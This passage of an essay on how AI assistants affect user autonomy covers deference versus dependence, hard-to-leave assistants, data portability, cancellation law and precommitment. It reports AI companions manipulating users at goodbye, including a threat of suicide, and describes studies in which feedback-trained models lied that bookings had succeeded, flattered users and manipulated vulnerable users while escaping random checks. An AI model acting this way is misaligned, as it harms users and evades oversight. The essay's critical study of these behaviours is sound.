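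There is some evidence that using AI changes what people want. In experiments by Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, people said whether they would rather talk about an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then got one or the other at random. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had asked for a human. They may have found it better than they expected, which would be learning rather than adaptation. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations with an AI shifted preferences away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal.

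Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Situating Vulnerability* that agreement is not evidence of autonomy, because a user who has gradually handed over her judgment may be entirely satisfied. They would ask whether she had real alternatives, whether her reasons were her own, and whether she could have disagreed.

### Deferring to a good adviser

Sensible people defer to others all the time. A patient who takes the antibiotic her doctor prescribes gives up nothing worth keeping, and she would be foolish to insist on working out the dose herself. In *The Morality of Freedom*, Joseph Raz argued that following an authority is normally justified when it makes a person more likely to do what they already have reason to do than relying on their own judgment would. If Ana's assistant is better than she is at spotting when two of her medicines shouldn't be taken together, she should listen to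 it.

Sharma and colleagues accept this. A doctor controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about her own health. This creates the potential for disempowerment, but whether she is disempowered depends on how the doctor uses that position. They also don't object to every loss of skill. Few sailors can now navigate by the stars, but satellite navigation has left them no worse off. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly regards delegation as harmless when the delegate is reliable and people rarely need the skill it replaces.

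This reply is right about medicines and navigation. It is weaker for choices such as whom to befriend, where deciding for oneself can matter more than deciding well, as Raz also recognised. The comparison with a doctor also leaves out several protections. A patient sees her doctor a few times a year about one part of her life, she can ask another doctor, and her doctor doesn't write to her friends. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) raises the further worry that an AI may serve a person's stated goal while making her less able to revise it.

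### How to tell deference from dependence

Both can feel the same to the person, so it helps to look for differences that someone else could observe. Three questions seem most useful.

| Question | Deference | Dependence | A way to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can she still disagree? | She sometimes overrules the assistant, and her decision takes effect | She accepts everything, or the assistant alters what she asked for | She writes down her own choice before seeing the assistant's |
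| Can she check? | She can judge the advice herself or ask someone who can | The assistant is her only source | She takes one of its decisions to another adviser |
| Can she manage without it? | She could do the task, find other help or relearn it in time | Something important would go wrong first | She turns it off for two weeks |

In the first test, Ana makes her own choice before she sees the assistant's. This adapts an idea from Margondai and colleagues, who suggest that doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. If Ana's choices still sometimes differ from the assistant's, and she sometimes keeps hers, she is still able to disagree with it. This test is better than counting how often she overrules the assistant, because someone who never does may have an excellent assistant or may have stopped checking its decisions.

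Failing only the third test proves little. Patients cannot operate on themselves, but they can question a surgeon and choose another. A person who fails all three tests cannot tell when the advice gets worse, and would have no alternative even if she could.

The answers can also differ between areas of life. Ana might pass all three tests on food, because she can taste the soup, compare prices and relearn to cook within a few weeks. If her assistant has answered her friends' messages for three years, she may fail all three on friendship, because she doesn't know what it told them and some have stopped writing.

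## What makes an assistant hard to leave

Suppose Ana fails all three tests on friendship and decides to move to a rival assistant. Her old one may try to talk her out of it. It also holds three years of her records and is connected to a dozen of her accounts, and she has to cancel the subscription. Any of these can stop someone who has decided to leave, even if she has kept her skills and could manage well without help.

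### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Most research on how AI systems respond when people are leaving is about companion apps, which offer friendship or romance. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had dated an AI companion as young adults. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats.

One woman's companion on Character.AI was based on a character from a book she hadn't read. It seemed like a gentleman at first, but later it called her an idiot and told her to change out of a dress before a party. When she wanted to break up, it said it would kill itself if she left. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat frightened her so much that she is afraid to try another AI relationship.

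Other participants met milder resistance. A Replika user who planned to delete the app after an exam had a farewell conversation that made her doubt her decision. A Kindroid user tried to leave but went back because the characters' moving faces seemed so lifelike. Another woman's companion blocked her during arguments. She used up her free daily messages trying to win it back, then had to pay for more.

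Six of the 16 relationships had ended by the time of the study, so people do leave. The participants chose which excerpts to share, and a few had already posted publicly about their relationships. The study therefore shows that companions sometimes behave this way, but not how often.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and two colleagues measured how often companion apps use emotional manipulation when a user says goodbye. They examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps, using a language model to play the user. On five of the apps, an average of more than a third of the replies used at least one of six tactics. Some replies complained that the user was leaving already, or mentioned a new selfie the user might like to see. Others claimed to need the user, demanded to know where they were going, or carried on as though nobody had said goodbye. In the most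 aggressive replies, the character grabbed the user's arm. The rate ranged from under a fifth on Chai to more than half on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, used none of these tactics, so it is possible to build a companion app without them.

De Freitas and colleagues ran experiments with about 3,300 American adults, some of whom received a manipulative reply when they said goodbye to a chatbot. These replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The multiple is large partly because people who got a plain goodbye sent almost nothing afterwards. Those who stayed did so out of curiosity or anger, and enjoyment didn't explain the effect.

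In the last experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app and criticise it to others. Needy and coercive replies had the strongest effect. A company that monitors these reactions might therefore drop the threats but keep tactics that are harder to recognise, such as offering a selfie. These experiments covered single conversations, so they can't show whether a manipulative farewell keeps anyone using an app for months.

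Deleting the app normally ends the pressure, whereas an abusive partner may pursue someone long after a separation. The user may still find it hard to delete the app.

### Goodbyes from general assistants

*Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, describes seven types of design that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users serve the product's interests instead of their own. These include starting arguments, asking for care and isolating users from other people. The evidence includes the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults.

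Researchers found that general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude often prolong a conversation by praising the request, answering it, and then offering something more, such as other ways to cook potatoes. AI companions are more direct. When one user worried about missing a nine o'clock curfew, a companion replied that a few more minutes wouldn't hurt.

The line between companion apps and general assistants isn't sharp, since six of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants had dated general assistants. When one told ChatGPT he was tired of studying, it replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. But these users were in romantic relationships with their assistants, which presumably affected the replies. We probably can't learn much from the companion-app rates about how an assistant responds when someone stops using it to order groceries.

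A planning assistant's attempts to keep Ana would probably sound more practical. If she cancels on Wednesday and the electricity bill is due on Friday, she needs to know that the assistant won't pay it. A message about how much better she has slept since she joined is harder to judge, because it may be true but sent only to keep her subscribed. One way to tell is whether the assistant also volunteers reasons to leave, such as a cheaper rival.

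Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept the end of a relationship gracefully. For a planning assistant, this could mean mentioning anything urgent once, confirming that the user wants to go, and sending no messages afterwards. Hiniker and colleagues suggest banning companies from optimising for engagement. That would be a much bigger change, but it would address a cause that a rule about farewells might not.

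### Why training can teach an assistant to cling

No designer has to decide that an assistant should plead with its users. Suppose a company trains its assistant to maximise the total reward from all future sessions with a user, where the reward might be a satisfaction score. Once the user leaves, the rewards stop. If each session earns a reward of *r* and the user has a chance *p* of leaving after each one, then:

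expected total reward = *r* + (1 − *p*)*r* + (1 − *p*)²*r* + … = *r*/*p*

The table compares three versions of the assistant. In the last one, pleading annoys users, so each session earns less, but fewer users leave.

| | Reward per session | Chance of leaving after each session | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 1.0 | 5% | 20 |
| Plain goodbye, better service | 1.1 | 5% | 22 |
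| Pleading goodbye | 0.9 | 4% | 22.5 |

In this example, pleading with the person to stay cuts the chance of leaving by a fifth and the reward per period by only a tenth. This raises total reward more than making the whole service 10% better would. Pleading raises total reward whenever it cuts the chance of leaving by a larger proportion than it cuts the reward per period.

During training, the assistant produces many different replies to a goodbye. In a few, it will plead with the user to stay, if only because people plead in the novels and messages that language models learn from. If users who get those replies stay longer, training for retention makes such replies more common. The engineers might see only that retention has improved.

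Pleading doesn't always benefit the company. If it irritated people so much that 6% left after each session, the total would fall to 15. The complaints in De Freitas's last experiment suggest that this could happen. A company that counted only the messages people sent that evening would miss this and conclude that pleading worked.

Whether training favors pleading also depends on how much weight it gives to future sessions. If only the current session counted, a plain goodbye would score 1 and pleading 0.9. If each session counted for 90% as much as the one before, pleading would still score lower, with 6.6 against 6.9 for the goodbye. Pleading scores higher only when that percentage is above about 95%. But giving future sessions less weight helps only if the reward measures something like satisfaction. If the company rewards the number of messages, pleading can score higher within a single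 session, because people who answer a plea send more messages.

At least one company has trained chatbots on engagement data. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes using such data from the Chai app to select replies. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. Some of this may reflect better conversation. Of the five apps that used manipulative farewells, Chai used them least often, so training for engagement doesn't necessarily make them common.

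### Experiments on training from user feedback

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) showed why this problem is hard to remove. The paper dropped the usual assumption that a person's preferences stay fixed. In its model, preferences can change and an AI system can help change them, so the designer has to decide which preferences count.

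In training, scoring each outcome by what Ana wants at the time rewards the assistant for making her easier to please. Scoring every outcome by what she wanted at the start removes that incentive, but the assistant may then hold her to wishes she has outgrown. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either risked encouraging unwanted influence or made the system too cautious to be of much use.

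An assistant that made Ana less interested in alternatives would make her more satisfied and less likely to leave, even if it never pleaded with her to stay.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users. In one task, models learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed, because users who believed this gave better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Someone who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. Adding safety training or filtering the training data with another model helped in some cases, but in others it made the manipulation subtler.

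Later work has produced similar results in more realistic settings. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14%, even though the models had instructions to be truthful.

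The standard preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested didn't consistently favour disempowering answers, so ordinary training may be less dangerous than training on raw ratings. None of these studies measured how a model responds to a goodbye, and an outside audit can't show whether a companion app pleads because of its training or because someone instructed it to. The idea that training can produce pleading is therefore an inference, though a well-supported one, and nobody has shown that training explains the farewells on companion apps.

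### What Ana can take with her

Even if Ana's assistant is designed to act in her interest, it is hard to leave because a new one won't have details such as her walnut allergy or the fact that her sister never answers the phone before ten. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let users download their past conversations, but a file of three years of chats can't do what her assistant does, and Ana may not want to give all of it to another company.

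The stored memories matter more. Anthropic gives people switching to Claude a prompt that gets their old assistant to list everything it remembers about them. They then paste the list into Claude. This is quick and lets them read and correct the list before pasting it, but it relies on the old assistant to give a full account. Since 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on past conversations as well as its list of saved memories, so copying the list may leave out things that shape its answers.

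| What Ana relies on | Whether she can move it |
|---|---|
| Past conversations | Usually, as a downloaded file |
| Stored memories | Partly, as text she can copy |
| Standing instructions, such as "no meetings before nine" | Yes, if she can find them all and type them in again |
| Access to her email, bank and shops | No, because she has to authorise the new assistant herself |
| The company's inferences about her | Mostly not |

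A user who switches assistants is right to want to authorise the new one separately for each account, since nobody should be able to transfer access to her bank by copying a file. But this takes time, and she may not remember every account. Leaving is harder still if the old assistant opened accounts using an email address that only it controls, because cancelling the assistant could lock her out of them.

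A company could help a user leave by giving her a list of every connected account, regular payment and unfinished task. She could then use the old and new assistants together for a month, moving one area of life at a time. That month would cost more, but she would find out what she had forgotten before it caused trouble.

Ana is better off without some of the information she leaves behind when she switches assistants. The old assistant's record of her may include three years of refused invitations, and Yang's experiments suggest that such a history can override a new request. If she wants to start going to Thursday drinks, a new assistant without that record may serve her better.

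### What European data law covers

Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people in the European Union a right to data portability. They can get the personal data they have "provided" to a company in a format that other software can read, and can pass it to a competitor. The company must send the data directly to the competitor if this is technically feasible. The right applies only where the company processes the data by automated means and relies on the person's consent or a contract with them, as an assistant's maker often will.

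According to guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2017, "provided" data also includes what a company observes as someone uses a service, such as heart rate readings from a fitness tracker, but not what the company infers from those observations, such as an assessment of the person's health. Ana could use Article 20 to take a record of when she accepted or dismissed each bedtime, but not the company's conclusion that she gives in most easily at ten at night after a bad day.

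A reasonable argument for this limit is that the company did the work of drawing the inference, and a rival could otherwise get it for free. Still, Ana has an interest in knowing about a conclusion that someone could use to influence her. Article 15 gives her a separate right to see the personal data a company holds about her, which can include inferences, but it doesn't require the company to provide them in a form that a rival can import.

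The right to portability also mustn't harm other people's rights. Ana's archive contains her friends' messages, and perhaps an account of one friend's divorce. She can probably keep these for her own use, but a rival company shouldn't use them to profile her friends.

The Digital Markets Act goes further by requiring the largest platforms to let users transfer their data continuously and in real time, not just through an occasional download. This requirement applies only to services that the European Commission has designated, which can include virtual assistants.

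Neither law ensures that the rival assistant can use the data it receives well. If the old assistant files "no walnuts" under health and the new one checks only shopping preferences, Ana may still get walnuts after a successful transfer. A common format for memories and instructions would help, and so would showing Ana what the new assistant has understood before it orders any food.

### When cancelling is harder than joining

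The best-documented example of a difficult cancellation is Amazon Prime. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in June 2023, alleging that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard for them to leave. According to the complaint, customers could join in one or two clicks, but cancelling involved four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon internally called the process Iliad, after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War.

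In September 2025, days into the trial, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers, without admitting wrongdoing. It also agreed to give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime and to make cancelling easy. Amazon received about $44 billion from subscriptions in 2024, so the $2.5 billion settlement cost it roughly three weeks of that income.

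In 2022, after complaints to the European Commission, Amazon agreed to let customers in Europe cancel in two clicks, so the technology did not require the longer process in the United States.

The FTC had also issued a general "click to cancel" rule in October 2024, which would have required businesses to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, six days before its main provisions were due to take effect, because the FTC had skipped a preliminary economic analysis that the law requires for rules with large costs. Since the court's objection was procedural, the FTC can try again. A 2010 law still requires online sellers to provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges, but it leaves courts to decide what counts as simple.

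Britain is due to introduce new subscription rules in January 2027. According to Subscription Compass' *Digital subscriptions and apps*, under the draft regulations people who buy only digital content can lose their initial cooling-off right once the supply begins, if they first give express consent and meet one other condition. If this applied to an assistant, users could lose the right before they knew what living with one was like.

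Planning assistants could make cancelling much easier than for other products. Ana's assistant can already act through her accounts, so she should be able to tell it to cancel itself. If it refused, she could ask a rival assistant to do it. Muse has waited on hold with a dental insurer for a user, and an agent that can do that can probably get through a cancellation process with fifteen options. Companies might respond by blocking other companies' agents from their cancellation pages, perhaps for good security reasons.

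### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed a broader law, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), on 11 November 2026. It would replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which the Commission says it conceived for a market without subscription-based digital services. Every online subscription would need a termination button, and people could cancel in a few clicks, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act*. Companies would also have to send reminders before renewals. A free trial could turn into a paid contract only if the customer actively agreed, as Nordqvist (2026) explains in *EU proposal would require consent before a free trial becomes a paid*.

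The proposal would ban ten manipulative practices outright, and some of it would apply to what an assistant writes when a user tries to leave. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists two of the banned practices as repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision and deliberately making it complicated to refuse. An assistant that answered Ana's cancellation with one plea after another might well break the ban on repeated attempts.

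According to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), the proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. So if a free AI companion manipulated a user who tried to say goodbye, the company couldn't defend this by saying that the user had bought nothing.

A separate article of the proposal covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, endless scrolling and some interactions with AI. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and another recent one, the KIDS Act, are the first to use the term "addictive design" in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text. A leaked draft covered AI systems that use simulated relationships to prolong a conversation, according to press reports described in 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀*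 (2026).

For adults, companies would mostly have to provide an off switch. The Commission considered requiring these features to be off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, thinks an off switch leaves too much work to users and could repeat the experience of cookie banners. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in, though these respondents are not a neutral sample. An off switch would still help Ana if the company remembered her choice, as the Amsterdam court ordered Meta to do with its feed setting.

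ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, argues that the proposal goes too far. It objects that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that "excessive" use could also describe reading a good book. This is a fair criticism of the word "addictive", but it does little to weaken the case for rules on cancelling or on pestering people who have said no, because those rules don't depend on anyone having a disorder.

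The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, is stricter about minors. It would require AI companions open to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency, and the rule would extend to general chatbots (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Roeingh asks how a company could test for a harm that may appear only over time. Testing goodbyes would be much easier, since De Freitas and colleagues did it from outside the companies.

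The Digital Fairness Act will not help anyone who wants to leave an assistant this year. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it, and it would apply only 12 months after coming into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Companies that broke it could be fined up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

Making it easier to leave would also help some people more than others. Leaving costs Rosa $200 a month in the first year, and she has $100 to spare. If a law abolished her cancellation fee and a common format let her move her records for free, the cost would fall by $25 a month. She would still be $75 a month short, because most of the cost is the money she would lose from her employer and insurer.

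## When a person asks to be bound, or control does them good

Rosa would welcome any change that made leaving easier, but some people want leaving to be hard. A man who gambles away his wages might ask his assistant to keep him off betting sites for a year, even on nights when he begs it to let him in. If the assistant gives in whenever he insists, it can't keep him off the sites as he asked.

His request is an example of precommitment, binding oneself now so that one cannot easily choose otherwise later. Such requests are a serious problem for the idea that software should always leave people a way out. Some philosophers go further and argue that it can be right to stop people from making terrible mistakes even if they never asked for help.

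### Ulysses and the sirens

In Homer's *Odyssey*, the sirens' singing lures sailors to their deaths. Ulysses wants to hear it and survive, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. He tells them to tighten the ropes if he asks to be freed. They do so when he asks, and untie him once the ship is out of earshot.

Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) made the story in its title the standard example of precommitment. On Elster's account, people bind themselves when they make a particular later choice more likely by changing something outside their own heads, so giving a friend the car keys before a party counts, but just resolving to drive home sober doesn't. Ulysses wasn't perfectly rational, or he could have listened to the Sirens and sailed on without being tied to the mast, but he knew his weakness and planned around it.

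The ropes took an option away from Ulysses. Other devices only make an option more expensive or make the person wait for it. Economists have tested the first two kinds on bank customers and smokers in the Philippines.

### Savings accounts that stay locked

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a rural bank that offered 710 customers a new savings account. It paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account, but customers couldn't withdraw anything until they reached a date or savings total they had chosen. Someone with no self-control problems would gain nothing from the lock, but 202 people (28%) opened an account. Women who were impatient about money now but patient about money later were especially likely to open one.

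After a year, people chosen to receive the offer had saved an average of 411 pesos (about $8) more than a comparison group, even though most of them had turned the account down. That was about 80% of what they had held at the start. Some of the increase may have come from the bank's visit rather than the lock. A third group received a visit encouraging them to save in their existing accounts, and the difference in average savings between this group and the people offered the lock could have been due to chance. But the people offered the lock were more likely than the third group to have increased their savings at all.

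The average doesn't show how many accounts failed. Half never received another deposit after the opening 100 pesos. Customers who had picked a date only had to wait for it, but of the 62 who had picked a total, only six reached it within the year. The rest couldn't withdraw even their first 100 pesos until they reached the total, unless they could document a hospital bill, a death in the family or a move out of the area. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months, so they didn't turn the lock into a formality.

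Some customers may have been protecting the money from other people. In a follow-up, *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, Ashraf and colleagues found that married women with little bargaining power at home spent 1,457 pesos more on things like sewing machines and kitchen appliances when the bank offered them a locked account of their own. A wife who can't withdraw her savings has a good reason to refuse when her husband asks for them.

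### Paying to fail at giving up smoking

The same bank later offered smokers a harsher contract, in an experiment by Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010). Smokers put money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back without interest, and those who failed or didn't turn up lost all of it to charity.

Of 781 smokers who received the offer, 83 (11%) signed. They deposited an average of about 550 pesos, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes over the six months. In a surprise test at 12 months, when no deposits were at stake, smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than those who hadn't, an increase of more than a third over a low quit rate.

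Even the lower estimate may be slightly too high. It implies that about 27 extra people quit smoking, but only 29 customers passed the test at six months, and some of them would presumably have quit anyway. Karlan was also president of a company that offers commitment contracts online, as the paper discloses. But the smokers who received the offer were chosen at random, so a difference in willpower between the groups is unlikely to explain the result.

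Two-thirds of those who signed failed and lost their deposits. Most had stopped making deposits early, so they lost about 277 pesos on average, while those who passed had risked about 1,080. Giné and colleagues suggest the loss might have been worth it for some, since several said they had at least spent less on cigarettes.

### Why people choose the wrong contract

John (2015), in *When Commitment Fails*, takes the failures more seriously. In another Philippine experiment, customers could open an account that required regular deposits and choose their own penalty for missing them. About 27% of those offered the account accepted. The offer raised average bank savings by 585 pesos, about four times as much as offering an account that only restricted withdrawals. But 55% of those who signed up broke the contract and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, or about a day's wage.

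Bad luck doesn't explain this well. If illness or lost work had been the main cause, people would have dropped out at various points, but nearly everyone either stopped right after the first deposit or finished the plan. John thinks many knew they had a problem with self-control but underestimated it, so they chose a penalty too small to change their behaviour and then had to pay it. Four in five had picked the smallest penalty available. People who understood their weakness better were less likely to sign, and less likely to fail if they did.

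A company could therefore truthfully advertise that its locks raise average savings, even though most customers who use them pay a penalty. The experiments still show that some people want to be bound and benefit from it, so a ban on binding would hurt them. But a person's request for a lock is weak evidence that the particular lock will help.

### Conly's case for coercion

If people are bad at choosing their own restraints, perhaps someone else should choose for them. In *Against Autonomy*, Conly (2013) defends "coercive paternalism", meaning laws that force people to do what is good for them. Her recommendations include banning cigarettes, limiting restaurant portions and requiring people to save more.

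Conly starts from a case that few would dispute. If a man is about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink, a bystander should grab his arm, even if the man has heard the warning and doesn't believe it. She argues that many ordinary choices are similar. Most smokers wish they had never started, and they started because people reason badly about distant risks, even when they have been told about them. Letting them suffer the results out of respect for their autonomy seems to her more cruel than respectful.

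She criticizes libertarian paternalism because nudges manipulate people, which fails to respect their reason, and leave the bad option available, so people go on choosing it. She also sees no clear line between discouraging and forbidding. If a government may tax cigarettes until smokers can't afford them, it is hard to explain why it may not ban them.

Conly doesn't think that every useful restriction is justified. She sets four criteria:

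- The restriction prevents something that conflicts with the person's own long-term goals, and not with goals that others think they should have.
- It works.
- Its benefits are greater than its costs, including the distress of being forced.
- It is the most efficient way to prevent the activity.

She thinks New York's ban on trans fats in restaurants passes easily. A year-long voluntary campaign had achieved nothing, the ban cut the share of restaurants using them from 50% to under 2%, and nobody misses the taste. She is much more doubtful about the city's plan to stop people from buying sugary drinks with food stamps. Recipients could still pay cash or switch to juice with just as many calories, they would lose something they enjoy, and the rule might suggest that poor people don't deserve small pleasures.

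### Mill's reply and his exception

John Stuart Mill held that power over an adult is justified only to prevent harm to others. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argues that others should warn someone who knowingly takes a risk, but not forcibly stop them. Lichtenberg's *For Your Own Good* (2016) gives Mill's main reasons: people care more about their own welfare than officials do, they know their own feelings and circumstances best, and outsiders who interfere usually do so wrongly and in the wrong place. She accepts much of the first reason but doubts the second, since people often misjudge their circumstances.

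An assistant with access to Ana's bank account may know some of her circumstances better than she does, which further weakens Mill's second reason. But his first reason is no weaker, because the company surely cares less about her welfare than she does.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in a review of *Against Autonomy*, objects that Conly treats freedom as one good among many, which can be traded against health or long life. On Dworkin's reading, Mill thought that running one's own life was part of what made it good, even for people who do it badly. Dworkin also mentions people who value other things above their health, such as cancer patients who refuse chemotherapy to stay fertile. Conly's first criterion should protect them, since it refers to their own goals. But officials would have to know those goals to apply it, and they can't ask every person a general law covers.

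Conly rejects the worry that paternalism makes people childish, arguing that guided practice in good decisions makes them better at deciding. This may be true of habits. But in the fractions experiments, people who mostly asked an assistant for answers later did worse on their own, so it matters whether the guidance leaves people any decisions to make.

In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill generally trusts people to judge their own interests, but makes an exception for irrevocable decisions about the distant future. That trust rests on people's experience, especially their present experience. Someone deciding now doesn't yet have the relevant experience, and can't correct the decision once they do. Mill therefore wanted legislators to be very wary of contracts in perpetuity. If the law enforced such contracts at all, it should require that people had entered them with care, and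 should let an impartial authority release anyone with a good enough case. He had marriage particularly in mind.

### Ana wants a cello

On 1 November, worried about her credit card debt, Ana told her assistant to block any purchase over $300 until the end of January. In early December she finds a second-hand cello for $900 and tells the assistant to buy it. The assistant refuses and quotes her instruction back to her.

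Conly's criteria don't settle the matter. Paying off the debt and learning the cello are both Ana's own long-term goals. The block works only if she can't pay with another card. How much she loses by it depends on whether the seller has another buyer, and a two-day wait might prevent a rash purchase just as well. In any case, Conly wants a democratic government to decide such things, partly because officials aren't the ones facing the temptation. She rejects letting private individuals interfere with one another as they see fit. A company that might earn a commission on the cello, or want to boast about how much its users save, has even less claim to that authority. So even if Conly is right about cigarettes, her argument doesn't justify the company in blocking a purchase that Ana never asked it to block.

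But Ana did ask, and Mill's advice to warn her and then stand aside would defeat the purpose of her instruction, which was also her own free choice. His point about experience is more helpful, because it suggests asking what she has learned since November. If she has borrowed a cello for three weeks, loved it and had a teacher check the price, she knows things she didn't know in November, and her new decision deserves more weight. If the only change is that it is 11 at night and she has just watched a sad film about a cellist, her November judgment was at least as well informed.

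The assistant may not be able to tell these cases apart, especially since Ana has an incentive to describe the second as the first. It also shouldn't assume that her earlier, stricter wishes are her real ones. People sometimes make harsh rules when they feel guilty and are right to drop them later.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a more extreme version of the problem. A young Russian who will inherit land wants to give it to the peasants, but fears that he will lose his ideals. He signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks. Decades later, he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thought the wife might reasonably feel that she had made her promise to the young man, and that the older one couldn't release her from it. Mill would presumably answer that the older man has decades of experience that the younger one lacked.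 Ana has changed much less in a month, so it is hard to see her as two people with competing claims, but someone still has to decide which of her instructions to follow.

### How psychiatric advance directives settle it

Mental health services have had to answer this question in practice. A psychiatric advance directive is a document in which a person who is well states what treatment they want, or don't want, during a future crisis. Some people with bipolar disorder use one to ask for treatment that they expect to refuse when the crisis comes. This kind of request is called a Ulysses contract or self-binding directive. The person may refuse treatment because a manic episode can feel wonderful even while they spend their savings and alienate their family.

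Many people who might use self-binding directives like the idea. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021), Gergel and colleagues analysed comments from 565 people in the UK with the condition. About 82% were in favour, mostly because their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. Another 12% were against, some because they thought their wishes during an episode were valid too or feared for their human rights. The respondents chose to take part, so the figures may not hold for everyone with bipolar disorder.

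The legal test is mostly whether the person can make this decision now, rather than which self is the real one. In Washington State, someone who still has that ability can revoke a directive, but someone who has lost it can revoke only if they reserved that right when they wrote the document. A directive there can authorise at most 14 days in hospital at a time. In the Netherlands, which has had a law on self-binding since 2008, compulsory treatment under a directive also needs a judge's approval, so the clinician who wants to treat the patient doesn't have the final say.

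An earlier refusal can also limit what the state can do. A Vermont law once let courts override the directives of some psychiatric patients and order medication. Nancy Hargrave, who had used a directive to refuse psychiatric drugs, challenged the law, and in 2003 a federal appeals court ruled that it discriminated against people with mental illness.

By this standard, Ana gets her way. She is well and understands what a cello costs, so nobody could use a directive to overrule her. The locked savings accounts held competent adults to an earlier choice, but the sums were small and customers could still run the rest of their lives as they liked. It seems reasonable to let competent people bind themselves when little is at stake and the restriction is short, and to require much stronger grounds for enforcing anything more serious.

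Dementia is different because the person may never regain the ability to decide. A relative or court-appointed deputy may then lawfully manage their money, and could ask an assistant to block large purchases. That authority covers only decisions the person can't make, and the law on controlling behaviour has a separate best-interests test for carers who go too far. An assistant that notices a user becoming confused should alert someone the user has named rather than take control itself.

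### When binding is compatible with freedom

The savings experiments, Mill's exception and the directives point to four conditions:

- The person chose the rule while informed. They should know how to get out of it and how often people who sign up for it fail. John's customers might have chosen differently if they had known that more than half of them would pay the penalty.
- It covers a narrow matter. "No purchases over $300" is narrow enough, and "make me sensible with money" isn't. No rule should stop a person from cancelling the assistant itself.
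- It ends on a date. The savings accounts with a date opened by themselves, while those with a target could stay shut for years.
- Someone other than the assistant can release them. The company may profit from keeping the rule or from breaking it, and it can't be a fair judge of its own lock.

The last condition is hard to get right. The rule does nothing if the friend always says yes, and it leaves the person no way out if nobody answers the phone. The gambler could name a counsellor who works office hours, so that he can make his case but not at two in the morning. Ana could name her sister, who never answers before ten. By then Ana will have slept on it, and her sister can ask whether she has ever played a cello. This gives the sister some power over her, as Pettit would point out. But Ana chose her, and the power covers only one kind of purchase and ends in January.

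Release should also depend on reasons, not persistence. The bank in the Philippines asked for a hospital bill and would have given nothing to a customer who only pleaded. For a $900 cello, a plausible new reason is probably enough. A person who needs money for medicine should get it immediately, without having to find anyone.

### Rules that only look self-imposed

An abuser could exploit all this. Suppose a husband sits beside his wife while she tells her assistant to decline every evening invitation for a year, and he gets her to name him as the person who can release her from the rule. If anyone asks, he says she wanted help staying in. The record would look as if an adult had chosen a rule for herself, covering one matter and with an end date.

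Elster once described constitutions as societies binding themselves, but in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he concluded that the people who write them are often binding others. The wife's rule also binds someone other than its real author. It fails the first condition because she agreed to it out of fear, but the assistant can't tell that from the record. Prosecutors face the same problem with a victim's apparent consent.

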